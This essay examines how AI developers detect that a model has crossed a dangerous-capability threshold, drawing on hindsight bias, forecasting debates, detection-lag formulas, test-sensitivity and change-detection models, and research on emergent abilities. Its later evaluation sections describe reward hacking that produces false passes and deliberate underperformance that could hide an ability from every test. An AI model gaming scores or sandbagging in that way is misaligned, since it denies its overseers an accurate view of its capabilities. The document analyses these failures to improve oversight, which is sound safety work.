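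A dangerous ability in an AI model may also depend on several skills that each improve steadily, and become possible only when the last one is good enough. Testing the skills separately could then give warning that testing the whole ability would not. Fifteen of the trends in the data had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the period just after a jump is the worst time to be slow to respond, because more fast progress is probably coming.

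Hindsight weakens Grace's claim about the missile, however. She made it more than sixty years later, knowing that the missile had worked and which of the many trends of the 1950s had mattered.

### What people think they would have known

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment. In the first, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which was a British victory for one group, a Gurkha victory for another, and a different kind of stalemate for each of the other two. All the students then used the passage to estimate how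 likely each outcome had been.

Students who had not read an outcome gave the British, on average, a 34 percent chance of winning against the Gurkhas. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them a 38 percent chance, up from 21 percent among those who had read no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and students rated the reported outcome as more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

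Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected how relevant they found particular facts. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this detail 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

Fischhoff grants that it is reasonable to learn from an outcome, since if the Gurkhas won, they may really have been the stronger side. His second experiment is more telling because it gave new students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They mostly failed, and their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had never read an outcome. In the third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. *Hindsight bias* is this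 tendency to overrate how foreseeable an event was.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, two of which failed. The successful one had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, the one most relevant to judgments about missed signs. The size of the effect is less certain now than it was in 1975. Even if it were certain, an average from a student questionnaire would be a poor way for historians to correct for hindsight.

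Hindsight bias makes a missed sign stand out more than it did at the time, and it makes the people who missed it look careless. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that after the event a signal "is always crystal clear." When Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking apart, physicists saw it as one untested idea among many. Nobody has kept a list of the others, and hers now reads as a plain statement of the truth.

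A rule for responding to signs should be judged by how it would have performed on all of them, including those that meant nothing. The American network for detecting atomic tests is unusual because its staff numbered their alerts, so we know that taking every one seriously would have meant responding to 111 false alarms before the Soviet bomb. There is no such count for the odd counter readings of the 1930s.

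Anyone who investigates an AI developer after a late declaration faces the same problem. Once investigators know that a model had a dangerous ability, an ambiguous test score from five months earlier will look like proof. They can judge it fairly only if the developer recorded at the time what it thought the score meant and how many similar scores it was seeing. But hindsight bias does not excuse skipping an easy check that would have settled the matter, because that check was worth running however unlikely the ability seemed.

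### The argument that no alarm will sound

In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people should not expect a clear signal before *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) arrives. AGI means roughly an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky argued that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. He argued that a fire alarm helps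 more by creating common knowledge than by proving that there is a fire, because when everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argued that no development in AI would do the same for AGI, because people could always explain it away. When a machine first does something impressive, the task may have been easier than anyone had thought. Chess was supposed to require something close to general intelligence, but after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people concluded that it did not. He added that experts say a technology is decades away when they cannot see how to build it themselves, and that they feel this way both fifty years and two years before it arrives.

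Even the people who go on to build a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

The Wright remark is well attested, since Wilbur admitted to it in a 1908 speech in France. The Fermi figure comes from Leo Szilard, who recalled it about twenty years later. In Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility," and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten percent. He gave this estimate early in 1939, before anyone had measured whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. By the middle of March, both Fermi's group and Szilard had found such neutrons. Yudkowsky also recalled Fermi later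 saying that fission power might be fifty years off, but acknowledged that he had not kept the source.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky drew from it. People still tell both stories because the forecasts were so wrong, and nobody repeats forecasts that were about right. Both stories are also about predicting an event, which is a different problem from noticing that it has happened. Fermi knew at once when his reactor worked, and so did the Wrights when they flew. The mistaken American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb support Yudkowsky's claim better, because they come from documents of the time and not from memory.

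### Alarms that people build

Replying to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be, but doubts that fire alarms remove that embarrassment. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to.

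In her view, concern about a danger normally grows gradually. A few people worry early and put up with looking silly, they gather evidence, and others find it easier to join them. There was no moment when everyone suddenly agreed about the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, or about recombinant DNA. Restrictions on the chemicals followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups were already worried and investigating. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA after a handful of them had raised the alarm about certain experiments, and other scientists opposed them to the end.

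Grace admits that this process does not look obviously good enough for AI. Her examples don't remove the doubt, because they are cases in which concern did lead to action, and a process that takes years may be too slow for a technology that changes in months. Public worry about AI also seems to have come in surges, rather than as a single alarm or a slow rise. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one wave a year since 2023 in which safety concerns take over the public debate, though Sinha regards much of this as misdirected panic.

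Grace's most useful observation in her reply is that people build fire alarms. Someone chose how much smoke sets one off, and someone else wrote the rule that everyone must then leave the building. People can write a cautious rule long before an emergency without looking frightened, and whoever follows it later is only doing what it requires. A frontier safety policy tries to be this kind of alarm. Yudkowsky may well be right that no such alarm will arise naturally, but a policy can still work if the developer has fixed in advance what will trigger it. The comparison fails at detection, because a smoke detector responds to smoke automatically, whereas a developer's staff must interpret test results among colleagues who would mostly prefer that the results were insignificant.

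### Whether there is a moment to recognize

Yudkowsky and Grace both assume that AGI would be an important event, whether or not people saw it coming. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject this assumption in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They write that the atomic bomb was a true milestone because an explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and because the bomb's effects on the war and on world politics were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property.

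"AGI Is Not a Milestone" divides definitions of AGI into three kinds and finds a fault in each. OpenAI's 2018 definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work," describes the state of the economy, and nobody can test a model for it in a laboratory. Definitions based on how a system works inside, such as whether it truly understands causes, are hard to check. Definitions based on test scores are easy to check, but a system can meet them without being useful. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw marginal improvement.

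They argue that effects on the economy depend on adoption. Companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize work, which took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They conclude that people could only meaningfully call a system AGI in retrospect, after seeing its effects. Detection would lag, but there would be no specific event to detect at the time.

How slow adoption has to be is debatable. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organizations, which limits the speed. Ajeya Cotra asks whether models might get better at applying what they learn where data is plentiful to other tasks, which would loosen that limit. Narayanan and his colleagues have kept their position as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor,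 Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect people and organizations to set the pace of change.

The Turing test is a useful example of a capability threshold because a model has now passed it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted by text with a person and a program for five minutes picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time. Alan Turing had proposed the test 75 years earlier, and for much of that time people treated passing it as a sign that thinking machines had arrived. Yet the pass triggered no policy, and few people outside the field changed their plans. The result also depended on elicitation, since GPT-4.5 did much worse without the researchers' instruction to play a particular sort of person.

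Part of the reason so little followed is that the test measures how well a program imitates a person in a short chat, which turned out to be a poor guide to the rest of intelligence. But a swindler can use that skill to pose as someone's relative, and does not have to wait for companies to retrain their staff. A result can therefore matter because of what one person can do with it, even if it is unimportant as a milestone on the way to general intelligence.

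Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strong against thresholds that matter because of their broad effects, such as AGI itself or the replacement of most human work. A company that declared it had crossed one of these would tell governments little about what to do next. The argument does not carry over to a threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon, because one small group with access to the model is enough to cause the harm. Such a group still faces obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory skill, but society's slow adoption of AI does not hinder it. Their distinction between capability and power doesn't help here either. They argue that people can decline to give an AI system power over the world, which is a reasonable answer to fears about what the system might do by itself, but a person who wants to misuse the system supplies that power.

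Automated AI research is a harder case because only the developer has to adopt it, so the decades that electricity needed are a poor guide. *AGI is not a milestone* names other obstacles, such as the cost of computing and the need to collect data from the real world. But the essay allows that AI systems might improve themselves without such limits, and so calls for early warning systems. Toner (2026), who thinks the term AGI has outlived its use, advises anyone who expects AI to cause a sudden change to name the specific milestone that would trigger it, and she lists fully automated AI research as one.

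## How a detection lag can be calculated

A developer that has written down a threshold for a specific ability can estimate in advance how late it is likely to notice that a model has crossed it. The simplest estimate needs only a testing schedule and a rate of progress. Better estimates also account for false alarms and for tests that miss the ability.

### The wait for the next test

Suppose a developer tests its newest model every $I$ months, and the test always detects when a model has crossed the threshold. If the crossing is equally likely to fall at any point between two tests, the wait for the next test averages $I/2$ months and is at most $I$ months. Running the test and reading the results take another $p$ months, so the detection lag averages $I/2 + p$ months and is at most $I + p$ months.

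Models keep improving in the meantime. If capability doubles every $d$ months, then after a lag of $L$ months the newest model is past the threshold by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

The overshoot is the factor by which capability grows during the detection lag. Calculating it requires a measure of capability that can double. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the time horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, or about every 4.3 months. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

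A developer that tests twice a year and needs half a month for each evaluation has an average lag of 3.5 months, which gives an overshoot of $2^{3.5/4.3} \approx 1.76$. If the threshold is a time horizon of 8 hours, the newest model has a time horizon of about 14 hours by the time the developer learns of the crossing. In the worst case, the lag is 6.5 months, the overshoot is 2.85 and the time horizon is about 23 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so in that worst case the developer would know that the model was over the threshold but not by how much.

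The rate of progress matters as much as the schedule. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Doubling the rate of progress halves the doubling time, which squares the overshoot. The table shows the worst case for four schedules, again allowing half a month for the evaluation.

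| Time between tests | Longest lag | Overshoot if capability doubles every 4.3 months | Overshoot if it doubles every 2.15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| 12 months | 12.5 months | 7.5 | 56 |

A developer can limit how far a capability grows past a threshold before the next test by scheduling tests by progress instead of by the calendar. If it tests after every doubling in capability, the wait for a test adds at most a factor of two, however fast the doublings come. The developer then needs some other measure of progress, such as training compute, to decide when to test.

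The doubling time is a more reliable input than the time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 4.3 months per doubling, that shift equals more than five months of progress, so two analysts who agree on the doubling time could still date the same crossing five months apart.

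An overshoot of two also means different things at different task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that for AI systems, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but developers produce models one at a time. A new model may be well past the threshold when its training ends, in which case even immediate testing would show an overshoot.

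### Tests that can miss a crossing

Tests sometimes fail to show an ability that an AI system has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place every AI system on a single scale of danger, $y$. Nobody can observe the system's true level at time $t$, $y_t$. Testers have tests for different levels on the scale. A system always fails tests for levels above its own, but it may also fail tests for levels it has reached. The testers' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which the system passes a test, so it can be too low but never too high.

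How well the tests cover each level is the test sensitivity, $r(y)$. To see how it works, cut the part of the scale above the threshold $y^*$ into thin slices of width $\Delta$. The tests in the slice at level $u$ catch the system with a probability of about $r(u)\Delta$ and miss it with a probability of $1 - r(u)\Delta$. If the slices are independent, the chance that all of them miss is the product of these terms, which becomes an exponential as the slices get thinner. The chance that testers have detected the crossing by the time the system reaches $y_t$ is therefore

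$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral is the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the system's present level. It starts at the threshold because passing an easier test does not show that a system has crossed the threshold.

In the example that Bova and colleagues work through, the scale runs to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. They compare two sets of tests with constant sensitivity, one four times as sensitive as the other. They report expected lags of 0.5 and 1.5 steps, and a chance of just under 0.1 that the weaker tests miss the crossing completely. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. For a constant sensitivity $k$, the chance of a miss over the five levels above the threshold is $e^{-5k}$. That is 0.005 percent for $k = 2$ and 8.2 percent for $k = 0.5$. The expected lag, given that the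 tests do detect the crossing, is

$$\frac{1}{k} - \frac{5e^{-5k}}{1 - e^{-5k}}$$

which comes to 0.50 and 1.55 steps.

They then let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had written harder tests. For the weaker set, the area under the curve is now $0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.9$, and the chance of a miss is $e^{-0.9}$, or 41 percent. The table shows these cases and the reverse, where the tests are weak up to level 6 and strong above it. The last column treats each missed crossing as five steps late, which is the minimum possible lag for a miss.

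| Sensitivity from level 5 to 6 | Sensitivity from level 6 to 10 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag when detected | Average lag, counting misses as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.005% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.03% | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The first four rows agree with the figures that Bova and colleagues report. When the weaker tests lose their upper range, the average lag of the crossings they detect falls from 1.55 steps to 1.27, because they now miss the crossings they would have detected late. A developer that looked only at its detected crossings would wrongly think its testing had improved.

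If a system crosses the threshold undetected, only harder tests can catch it later. It is natural to leave these tests out, since a system that reaches the threshold is supposed to have triggered the safeguards already. In the example, five levels of testing above the threshold let a weak set of tests find the crossing 92 percent of the time. Raising the threshold into the range with few tests is even worse. With a threshold of 8 and a sensitivity of 0.1, the tests would miss 82 percent of crossings.

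Easier tests, by contrast, are valuable because they show the danger approaching. With constant sensitivity, the estimate settles about $1/k$ levels below the true level. Under the weaker tests, a system exactly at the threshold of 5 gets an average estimate of about 3.2, and a developer who took this at face value would expect nearly two more levels of safety. Bova and colleagues advise splitting a testing budget between the levels that models seem to have reached and the more dangerous ones above. They also simulate what happens if competition leads developers to spend less and less on new tests. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, and then sensitivity collapses just past the threshold. This could be worse than having poor tests from the start, because people would have learned to trust the results.

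Something like this drop has happened in practice. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that even its enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By February, Anthropic's quick biology tests were saturated. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

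### Noisy scores and the price of false alarms

Bova and colleagues assume in their model that tests never give false alarms. Statisticians who monitor factories, epidemics and computer networks cannot assume this, because their measurements fluctuate even when nothing has changed. E. S. Page published a standard method for such data, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in 1954. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from it.

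The method converts each new observation $x$ into a piece of evidence, $\ell(x) = \log\left(f_1(x)/f_0(x)\right)$, where $f_0(x)$ is how likely that observation is if nothing has changed and $f_1(x)$ is how likely it is after the change. The evidence is positive if the observation fits the changed state better and negative if it fits the old one better. A running total adds up the evidence but never falls below zero:

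$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\right)$$

The alarm goes off when $W_n$ reaches a level $b$ chosen in advance. $W_n$ has a floor at zero, so a long uneventful period cannot build up a negative total that later evidence would have to offset.

Suppose a model's weekly test scores, measured in standard deviations, follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 before a crossing and 1 after it. A score $x$ then adds $x - 0.5$ to a running total of the evidence of a crossing, which is reset to 0 whenever it would become negative. Scores of 0.3, −0.5, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.9 give totals of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.6, so an alarm set at 2 sounds in the fifth week.

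An older method, the Shewhart chart, judges each observation by itself. If it required a score of 2 to raise an alarm, it would not have raised one in any of the five weeks. Xie and colleagues explain that it loses information by ignoring past observations, which matters most when the change is small. A developer that checks only whether each new evaluation result is over the threshold is using a Shewhart chart. Several moderately high results in a row may be better evidence of a change than a single result that just reaches the threshold.

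A lower alarm level $b$ shortens the detection lag but makes false alarms more likely. Xie and colleagues show a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With $b = 2$, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations late. Lowering $b$ to 1 would make it react faster, but on this series it gives a false alarm at observation 112.

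In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden made this trade exact. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains, no method has the shortest average delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore asked which method has the shortest delay in the worst case, among all those whose false alarms are at least a given time apart on average. Write $\gamma$ for that average time, counted in observations. Lorden proved that CUSUM is the best possible as $\gamma$ becomes large. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the resulting delay:

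$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one observation provides after the change. For normally distributed scores that rise by $\mu$ standard deviations, $D = \mu^2/2$. For weekly scores, this gives the following delay.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay if scores rise by half a standard deviation ($D = 0.125$) | Delay if they rise by one standard deviation ($D = 0.5$) |
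|---|---|---|
| 100 weeks | 37 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 1,000 weeks | 55 weeks | 14 weeks |

The formula somewhat overestimates these delays, because a more exact version subtracts a constant from $\log \gamma$, but comparisons between the delays are more reliable. Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only half, since the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$. Halving the signal quadruples the delay, which is why, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out, faint changes take so long to find. A developer that wants to detect crossings sooner therefore gains more from better tests than from tolerating more false alarms.

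Tolerating false alarms can still be right when checking one is a small burden compared with missing a real event, as it was for the American network that monitored for atomic tests. If each alarm obliges a developer to hold back a product, its staff will want a much larger $\gamma$. They can avoid part of this conflict by investigating an alarm before deciding whether to hold back the product.

The formula assumes that scores jump once and then stay at their new level, which is unlikely if models keep improving. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the theory to signals that grow. The delay is then the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach $\log \gamma$. If the average score rises by 0.05 standard deviations every week after the crossing, the evidence accumulated after $n$ weeks is about $0.05^2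 n^3/6$. It reaches $\log 100$ after 22 weeks and $\log 1{,}000$ after 25 or 26, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about three weeks to the delay instead of 18. But the alarm comes sooner only because the danger is growing faster, so a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller overshoot.

All of these delays are measured in observations, and developers may not have many. If the scores in the table arrived every quarter instead of every week, even the shortest delay would be more than two years. A slow test is worth waiting for only if each result provides far more evidence than a result from a faster test. Large trials with human participants may meet this standard, though Anthropic's wet-lab trial produced a result that was both late and ambiguous.

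### How well real evaluations fit

Nobody can yet put a measured sensitivity into these formulas. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, and concluded that inferring $r(y)$ from such results is difficult. The calculations are more useful for identifying which changes to a testing program would help than for predicting a date, and some of their assumptions lead them to underestimate the lag.

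The calculation treats danger as lying on a single scale. But METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, because models are far better at some kinds of work than others. A developer could run a separate calculation for each ability, such as cyberattacks or help with biology. However, an attack may require several abilities together, and testing each one separately doesn't show when the combination becomes possible.

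The assumption that tests never give false passes is important because, in the model of Bova and colleagues, the estimate is the highest level passed and never comes down. If an AI model takes 100 tests for levels it has not reached, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. False passes do occur, for example when an AI model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for reward hacking with automatic checks and human reviewers, and corrects the affected scores. These checks are worthwhile, but they add to $p$, the time between running a test and knowing its result.

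Correlated errors can also cause tests to miss a crossing. If ten tests each have an even chance of missing an ability, and their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in a thousand times. If they share a flaw, such as a poor prompt or a missing tool, all ten can miss it half the time. Fermi's group had this problem in 1934, because repeating the experiment behind the same foil would never have shown them fission.

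For the same reason, repeating a task helps less than one might hope. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have failed all six attempts on fewer than 2 percent of tasks. Most of the information therefore comes from different tasks, and a developer that uses the number of runs as its sample size will overestimate the sensitivity of its evaluation.

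Deliberate underperformance does the most damage, because it may become more likely at the levels where detection matters most. Bova and colleagues expect it to lower sensitivity at higher levels of danger while the estimate stays accurate at lower ones, so results at the lower levels would not reveal the problem. Liang and colleagues show that change detection can still work when the signal fades after the change, but only if it fades slowly enough. Their guarantee fails once the evidence in the $n$th observation after the change shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A model that got steadily better at hiding an ability could produce such a signal. If it scored exactly as it would have without the ability, $D$ would be zero, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal the crossing.

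## Abilities that appear suddenly as models are trained and scaled

The formula for overshoot does not account for abilities that appear abruptly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often language models gain abilities this way and whether some reported jumps came only from how the tests were scored.

### Emergence, as researchers defined it in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Size is measured by training compute or by the number of parameters, which are the model's weights. On a chart of scores against size, the scores for an emergent ability stay near the level of random guessing and then rise sharply, so extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

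One early example is an arithmetic test given to several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. Scores stayed near zero through several tenfold increases in training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the compute used to train the version with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did not jump until about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives figures from another early study for adding three-digit numbers: 1 percent correct with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. These models are long obsolete, but their results began a dispute that still affects how one should interpret a low score.

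Even a model's developers could misread a chance-level score. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later beat chance without that redesign, so the design was not a permanent obstacle.

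### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from the researcher's choice of score. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As models grow, the probability $p$ of getting any one token right tends to rise smoothly. But an arithmetic test usually gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has $L$ tokens and the errors are independent, then

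$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

The same formula applies to any task in which every step must succeed. For a 30-step task, it gives the following results.

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right, out of 30 | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

From the first row to the last, the model gets about six more steps right, but it completes the whole task about 600 times as often. At 80 percent accuracy per step, a model that attempted 100 such tasks would most likely fail them all, and a tester could easily conclude that it lacked the ability.

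Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the curve became much smoother. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The jumps looked even sharper because they had only four sizes of GPT-3 to test, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

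Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a model's predictions could improve while its score stayed flat. They doubted that this explained everything, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking also hides progress. The probability a model gives the correct option can rise for a long time before it overtakes the others, and the model gets no point until it does.

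Berti and colleagues think the objection goes too far. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Counting correct tokens may therefore measure how much an answer looks like the right one more than it measures skill at arithmetic. Some jumps also remain under smoother scores, including those in French-to-English translation and in a test on the chemical elements. But the survey also describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections of public models, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

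The scoring rule probably explains many of the original cases, but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checks for any new claim: whether the jump still appears with a different scoring rule, subset of questions or prompt, and whether anyone can find a change inside the model that explains it.

### When harm depends on every step

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a policy on dangerous capabilities still has to deal with the jump. Someone who needs 30 steps to make a weapon has no weapon after completing 29, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one, and the last column of the table describes how the danger grows. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about the many practical and policy questions in which the outcome that matters is discontinuous.

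Accuracy on each step could rise from 80 to 90 percent while complete successes were still rare. Measuring the steps can therefore give a warning that measuring complete successes does not, as rocket speeds did before the 1957 missile. But a tester has to know what the steps are and measure them precisely. An improvement from 95 to 97 percent per step nearly doubles the rate of complete success, from 21 to 40 percent, so a small error in the forecast for each step becomes a large error in the forecast of danger.

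The formula also gives only the chance of success on a single attempt. At 80 percent accuracy per step, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a 71 percent chance of at least one complete success. Computer attacks are often easy to repeat, so a model could be dangerous while its score on a single attempt was still 0.1 percent. Repeating a laboratory procedure takes materials and weeks of work, so the single-attempt score is a better guide to the danger there.

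Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth curves by rescoring tasks on which others had already reported jumps. To foresee an ability, somebody has to choose the right measure before the jump happens. The evidence therefore isn't enough to support the more hopeful conclusion of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which said in a heading in its account of this research that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable."

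### The part that luck plays in training

A number called the random seed determines the random weights a model has when training starts. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so their charts cannot show how much the results depend on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add numbers longer than any in their training data and those that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seed.

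They then tried something similar with real language models. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5, a family of public models, with random numbers and trained 80 copies on each of several mixtures of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, copies of the smaller model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it could not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. Nearly all copies failed when the share was 5 percent, and none did when it was above 20 percent. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created the split. However, the groups differed mostly in their ability to follow a format, which is much simpler than the abilities in safety policies.

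Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when such abilities appear during training. They used checkpoints (saved copies) of the public Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model at the two largest sizes learned it, generally earlier in training than the smaller models did, and some smaller models never learned it. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between consecutive checkpoints.

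The rise coincided with changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words to use for the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, it could do most of what the later one could, so it had been missing only one part of the ability. But the researchers knew which patterns to copy only because the later checkpoint had already learned them.

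Tests on small models and trial runs are less reassuring if abilities depend on chance. If one in five training runs at a certain size produces an ability, three runs will all lack it about half the time. A developer that trains its largest model only once may then see the ability for the first time in that model. Random variation also helps explain why Sun and Wang found smooth curves even though individual models can learn suddenly, because averaging over thousands of models would blur jumps that happen at different sizes.

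### Grokking and hidden progress

Sudden learning within a single training run is easiest to study in very small networks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a network could memorize its training examples, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learn the general rule. They called this *grokking*.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside one such network. It learned addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

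The finished network represents each number as an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer. It does this at five frequencies, or rates at which the numbers wind around the circle. Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to define two measures of hidden progress. For one, they removed everything except the five frequencies from the network's output and checked how well it could still answer. For the other, they removed only those five and checked how much worse it did on the pairs it had trained on.

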